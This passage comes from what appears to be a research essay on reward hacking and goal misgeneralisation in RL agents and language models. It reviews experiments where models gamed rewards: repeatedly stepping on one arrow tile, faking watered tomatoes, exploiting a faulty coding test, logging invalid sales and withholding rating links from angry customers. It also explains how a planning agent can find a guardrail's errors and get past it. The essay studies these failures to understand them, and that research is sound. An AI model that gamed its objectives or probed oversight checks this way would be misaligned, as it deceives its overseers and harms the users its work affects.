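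This removes the planner that would use the model, so a more accurate model no longer speeds up the search for loopholes. The problem returns when the guardrail supervises an agent that does plan. Someone still has to define harm, and the agent's search can find cases where the guardrail's estimate is wrong. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans. If the agent submits 100 harmful plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The adversaries that beat KataGo found such errors in a fixed evaluator that was far better at Go than they were. Keeping the guardrail's verdicts out of the agent's training would help, as would preventing the agent from trying again after a rejection.

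### Evidence from more capable agents

Experiments support the claim that a stronger optimiser finds more loopholes, though the agents tested were model-free. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on flawed rewards in four environments, including traffic control and a simulated pandemic. They varied network size, training length, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and did worse on the true objective. Sometimes this shift was sudden. In one traffic task that rewarded a high average speed, a larger network learned to keep cars from merging onto the highway so that traffic already on it didn't have to slow down.

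If a world model makes an agent more capable, it could well increase loophole-seeking, as larger networks often did in Pan and colleagues' experiments. But those experiments didn't vary whether the agent had a model, and results for larger networks may not apply to agents that plan.

A related failure, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when the reward is correct. The agent learns to pursue something that coincided with the reward during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a model-free agent on the Procgen game CoinRun, with the coin always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

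A world model wouldn't automatically prevent this. If an agent learns its reward predictor from the same levels, the coin and the end of the level predict reward equally well. A planner that has the true reward function would go for the coin, provided its model still worked with the coin in a new place. With a separate reward predictor, a designer could test the agent's goal directly by showing the predictor a coin in the middle of a level and checking what it predicts. This advantage depends on someone thinking of the right test.

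Tests on language models provide more recent but less direct evidence. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. One of them, Boat Race, is a simplified CoastRunners. The agent gets a reward for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score measures progress around the track. The prompt includes the grid and the available actions but not the aim.

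| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In an example that Çağatan and Zhao describe, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off one arrow tile, and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before each move, completed laps. This difference doesn't establish that longer reasoning makes a model less likely to exploit loopholes, because the model that completed laps also earned far more of the observed reward. In the invented race, the better optimiser circles because circling earns more reward. The gridworld results can't show what Qwen3-235B-Thinking would do in that race.

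Another of the gridworlds contains a version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The agent should water tomatoes, but it can also step on a tile that makes all of them look watered. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an observed reward of 7.8 and a hidden score of 3.8, so both models received credit for tomatoes they hadn't watered.

Some agents behaved well because they misunderstood their environment, like the boat whose model did not include reappearing targets. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a very high hidden score in a test of whether agents avoid being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that interrupts it for an object to collect. A model that understood the tile's function better might have avoided the tile.

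Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward, which widened the gap between observed reward and hidden score. They attribute the wider gap to poor exploration, since the models started out competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly and then stuck with it. More optimisation didn't lead the models to the safer strategy, even though it was available.

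*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures how often language models exploit flaws in a task's specification. Its eight settings include a coding problem with one incorrect test, a sales assistant that can reach its quota only by logging invalid sales, and a customer-service agent that can withhold a rating link from angry customers. The paper compares four pairs of open models, each pair consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The training raised the rate of exploitation in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%.

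The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training data consists of coding problems, so the models may have learned particular tricks there. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning. Some of the increase also reflects greater competence, because the earlier models didn't always get far enough in the more complicated settings to be able to cheat.

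Their test of reasoning effort is more relevant to planning, since it changes how long a model reasons without changing its training. All six models in this comparison exploited flaws more often at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more effort reduced exploitation, and the two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning at all.

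These language models have no explicit world model to search for the best action. They may have an implicit one, but the experiments neither measure nor remove it. The results therefore support the narrower conclusion that reinforcement learning that makes a model better at solving problems can also make it more likely to exploit a flawed specification. None of the experiments with language models, with CoinRun or by Pan and colleagues compares an agent that has a world model with a matched agent that lacks one.

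### A comparison that would isolate the model

Such a comparison needs agents that differ only in their use of a model. SAC and the corrected version of MBPO would be a good pair for continuous control. For games, MuZero and the two matched Q-learners from the Procgen experiments, one with a model and one without, could help separate the effect of representation learning from that of planning. The experimenter should also run each model-based agent with the true simulator in place of its learned model, to test whether a more accurate model leads to more reward hacking, as it does in the boat race.

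Each task would come in two versions with identical dynamics, one with a sound reward and one with a loophole. The experimenter should also vary how hard the loophole is to find. In the boat race, for example, the targets could reappear after 1, 10 or 50 steps. A learned model might make a large difference when finding the loophole takes a long sequence of deliberate moves, but little when random exploration finds it within minutes.

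The experimenter would record the return each agent predicts, the return it receives and its score on the true objective. A predicted return well above the received return would suggest errors in the model or the critic, while a high received return with a low true score would suggest reward hacking.

The comparison also has to account for MBPO learning faster than SAC. After the same number of steps, MBPO may have found more loopholes simply because it has learned more. The experimenter could record how many steps each agent needs to master the sound version of the task, then train it for that many steps on the flawed version. If equally skilled agents hack equally often, the model only makes hacking start sooner, whereas if the model-based agents hack less, the model itself reduces hacking.

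Whether an agent finds a loophole is partly luck, so the three to ten training runs common in this field would not be enough to compare agents reliably. If one agent exploited a loophole in 50% of runs and another in 75%, an experimenter would need about 58 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The safeguards need separate tests, because an agent can have a model without anyone using it for oversight. To test oversight, reviewers could inspect the planner's proposed actions and a model-free policy running in a separately trained model. The experimenter would count the loopholes they caught and the good plans they rejected. To test reward replacement, the experimenter would correct the reward after the agents had started to exploit the flaw, recompute the rewards in both agents' buffers, and count the real environment steps each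 agent needed to recover. All tuning should use the sound version of the task, because choosing settings by the true score on the flawed version would give the agents information about the designer's intentions that the flawed reward leaves out.
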